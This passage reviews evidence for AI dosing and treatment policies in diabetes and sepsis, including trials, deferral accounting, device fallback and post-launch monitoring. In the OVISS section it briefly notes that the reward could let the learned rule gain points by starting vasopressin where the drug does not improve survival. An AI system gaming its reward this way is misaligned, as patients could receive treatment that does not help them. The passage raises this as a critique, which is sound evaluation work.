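One of the seven tested fully automated insulin delivery with AIDANET, a system that uses a small neural network to control the pump. Six adults with type 1 diabetes spent one week on AIDANET and one week on their usual automated pump. Their average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with their usual pump. When AIDANET ran without meal information, patients spent 67.7% of the time in range and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL. The time in range was just short of the consensus target, and the time below 70 mg/dL was well within the recommended limit.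 The study tested feasibility and had too few people to show that AIDANET was better or that severe events were rare.

A longer trial enrolled 108 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that automated dosing advice was non-inferior to physicians' advice over six months, both for keeping glucose in range and limiting low glucose.

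Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the seven systems had favourable safety profiles, with no increase in severe low glucose, ketoacidosis or serious adverse events. Time in range is better evidence of adequate treatment, because a system that gave slightly too little insulin could have the same safety profile. It would rarely cause low glucose and might still give enough insulin to prevent ketoacidosis.

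### RL-DITR and the AI Clinician

Frost and colleagues' review showed that prospective studies of reinforcement learning are rarer. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, one of the better-documented systems, which was trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, and another learns doses by using those predictions and imitating clinicians.

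Wang and colleagues first compared the system's doses for 40 past patients with those of an expert panel. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This measure ignores the direction of the error, so a system that always gave one unit too little would score the same as one that always gave one unit too much.

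Endocrinologists then judged RL-DITR's recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients on a ward. When they reviewed the recommendations again at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of them. Finally, 16 patients took part in a five-day trial without a control group.

| Share of time | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| In range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Above 10.0 mmol/L | 37.5% | 13.6% |
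| Below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Time in range rose by 24 points with almost no change in low glucose, which is what a safe and active policy should achieve. But all the patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate hospital meals. Physicians could also change the recommended doses, although they adopted 90.2% of them. Any competent insulin regimen might have produced some of the improvement, and it is impossible to tell how much without a control group.

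The AI Clinician is better known but has less prospective evidence. Festor and colleagues checked its hazardous decisions only in past records, and there appears to be no published evaluation of its effect on patients at the bedside. Researchers have instead studied how doctors respond to its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Experts chose half of them to include some cases where the AI Clinician's doses were similar to what clinicians had given and some where they differed.

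In a related experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients, including a mannequin they could examine, and prescribed fluid and vasopressors for the next hour. The AI advice was classified as safe or unsafe, and doctors who piloted the cases agreed with those classifications 93% of the time.

That level of agreement makes the experiment clear, but it also means the unsafe advice was fairly easy to recognise. Under-treatment can be harder to spot, because a policy that starts vasopressors an hour late in many patients may never make a recommendation that looks unsafe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* raises the opposite difficulty: if a learned policy improves on current care, some of its best advice will look wrong to clinicians. Only outcomes in real patients can show which unusual recommendations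 are improvements.

### OVISS, a policy that treats more often than clinicians

Some learned policies do not err towards withholding treatment. Patients in septic shock, dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis, usually receive norepinephrine first, and clinicians disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. The study derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

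| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to starting | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When clinicians' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Odds lower by that amount would reduce a mortality rate of 40% to about 35%. But the comparison used past records, and no clinician used the rule to treat a patient.

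Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) caution in *ABC'S of AI* that the records lacked important influences on survival, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics promptly. They note that the E-value was only 1.46, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could explain the whole result. They also note that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a smaller effect, a 5% reduction in the risk of death, which could be due to chance.

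The reward itself may have favoured starting vasopressin. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in norepinephrine, so about 20 hourly reductions could offset a death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine. The rule could therefore earn points by starting vasopressin even in patients whose survival the drug didn't improve.

A trial would need at least three groups: usual care, the learned rule, and a simple rule for starting early. OVISS would treat 87% of patients, which is close to treating everyone, and a hospital would not need the learned rule if the simple one saved as many lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared some simple rules with clinicians' decisions, but one of those rules waited for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a more relevant threshold.

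The main endpoint should be death, with a separate limit on harms such as reduced blood flow to the fingers or gut. The trial should also report how many patients in each group received vasopressin. If clinicians rejected most of the rule's recommendations, the groups would receive similar care and the trial would be a poor test of the rule.

The VASSPR trial addresses part of the question by comparing two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Clinicians start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and each hospital switches between the two thresholds every month. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and the investigators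 also monitor the share of patients who receive vasopressin.

VASSPR doesn't test the OVISS rule, and it could miss a benefit as large as the one OVISS suggests. Peltan and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. They expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold and 40% of those patients to die. If starting earlier reduced those patients' odds of death by 19%, mortality across the trial would fall by only about 3.5 points.

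### What happens after a deferral or an override

A policy can respond to uncertainty by deferring to a clinician instead of making a recommendation. Zhao points out that a policy that abstains appropriately may be more valuable than one that always acts. But the patient stays untreated until the clinician decides, so an unanswered deferral has the same effect as withholding treatment.

Suppose a policy recommends the drug for 120 of the 200 high-risk patients in the invented population and defers on the other 80. Clinicians follow all of its recommendations.

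| What clinicians do after deferral | High-risk patients treated | Missed-treatment rate | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 72 of the 80 | 192 | 4% | 28.8 |
| Treat 20 of the 80 | 140 | 30% | 21 |
| Treat none | 120 | 40% | 18 |

The policy's output is identical in every row, so an evaluation of the policy alone can't distinguish them. The evaluation has to cover the joint decision. For patients of kind X, the probability of treatment is

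J(X) = r(X) · a(X) + d(X) · c(X) + [1 − r(X) − d(X)] · o(X).

Here r(X) is the probability that the policy recommends treatment, and d(X) is the probability that it defers. Clinicians accept a recommendation to treat with probability a(X), treat after a deferral with probability c(X), and treat against the policy's advice with probability o(X). Replacing π(X) with J(X) in the earlier formulas gives the value, cost and missed-treatment rate of the care that patients actually receive.

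Hospitals should record when each recommendation appeared, what the clinician decided and why, and when treatment began. They should count overrides that add treatment separately from those that refuse it. A 5% override rate could reflect either, and the two call for opposite corrections to the policy.

In the Shanghai trial, physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9%). With so few overrides, the trial was a fair test of the system's doses, but it provides little evidence about whether physicians would catch a bad one.

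Researchers should also analyse every patient in the group to which they were randomised, including those for whom the policy deferred or a clinician overruled it. These are often the hardest cases, and leaving them out can make a policy that often defers look better than it is. VASSPR analyses all patients under their assigned strategy, whether or not clinicians used it.

Deferrals also need a deadline. For a patient in shock, the hospital might alert a senior clinician if nobody has responded within 15 minutes. For a decision about a long-term drug, a few days may be soon enough.

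### Fallback rules in automated devices

When its sensor fails, an automated device has to act before anyone can discuss what to do. Automated insulin pumps that lose the sensor signal commonly sound an alarm and return to the patient's preset background rate, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours of a pump stopping. A short pause in delivery makes sense when a working sensor shows that glucose is low, but a lost signal is not evidence of low glucose.

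US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for pumps that accept commands from separate dosing software address both over-delivery and under-delivery. Manufacturers must show that the pump delivers doses accurately, detects hazards such as blockages (a common cause of under-delivery), and keeps treatment safe when it loses its connection to the software. A pump can meet these requirements and still deliver too little if the software commands too small a dose, so the software needs its own clinical evidence.

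Dosing policies should be tested for both overdoses and underdoses. In AIDANET, a neural network replaced a conventional dosing algorithm. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the two differed by less than 0.0317 units per dose in 99% of cases, and never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is reassuring about overdoses at low glucose. A similar check at high glucose would look for underdoses, which can add up. If a pump delivered a dose every five minutes and each was 0.03 units too small, the patient would miss nearly 9 units a day.

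Trials should report how much time devices spend in fallback and what happens to patients during it. An average over the whole trial could hide several hours of high glucose each time the signal drops out.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring only adverse events can make a failing policy appear to improve. Suppose the invented hospital uses a policy that treats all 200 high-risk patients, until a change in the laboratory's software causes it to leave half of them untreated. Serious bleeds fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000 patients. If the hospital tracks only bleeds, the policy will look safer, even though deaths have risen from 110 to 125 per 1,000.

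Zhao recommends monitoring actions, outcomes, patient groups, overrides and data quality. A hospital could turn that list into a plan like this one:

| Measure | How often to check | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment rate at each level of severity | Monthly | A fall below the range seen in the trial |
| Missed-treatment rate, with a sample of records read by experts | Monthly | A rise overall or in any patient group |
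| Adverse events and deaths | Monthly, with severe events reported at once | More adverse events, or fewer alongside less treatment |
| Overrides, deferrals and response times | Weekly | Clinicians adding treatment more often, or leaving deferrals unanswered |
| Missing or delayed data | Daily | More cases in which the policy makes no recommendation |

The hospital has to track the treatment rate separately for each level of severity because the overall rate also falls when patients are less ill. It also needs enough patients at each level to distinguish a real drop from chance. Suppose that 90% of high-risk patients received treatment in the trial, and the hospital sees 50 such patients a month. It could start a review whenever 40 or fewer receive treatment. If the true rate is still 90%, this would happen by chance in about 2.5% of months. If the true rate has dropped to 75%, it would happen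 in about 84% of months.

A hospital with only ten high-risk patients a month can't react as quickly. If its trigger is six or fewer patients treated, it would catch the same drop in only about 22% of months. It should combine data from several months or share results with other hospitals that use the policy.

Treatment may fall for legitimate reasons, such as a new guideline that narrows the use of the drug or more patients choosing comfort care. The trigger should therefore lead someone to read the records of untreated patients, and shouldn't automatically make the policy treat more.

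The hospital should also complete this review before retraining the policy on recent data. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less. Once a policy has stopped treating certain patients, the hospital also has few new records from which to learn that treatment would have helped them.

If the review finds a fault, the hospital should switch the policy off and return to usual care. It should then check that clinicians are treating patients as often as they did before launch, because they may have come to rely on the policy's recommendations to decide when a patient needs treatment.
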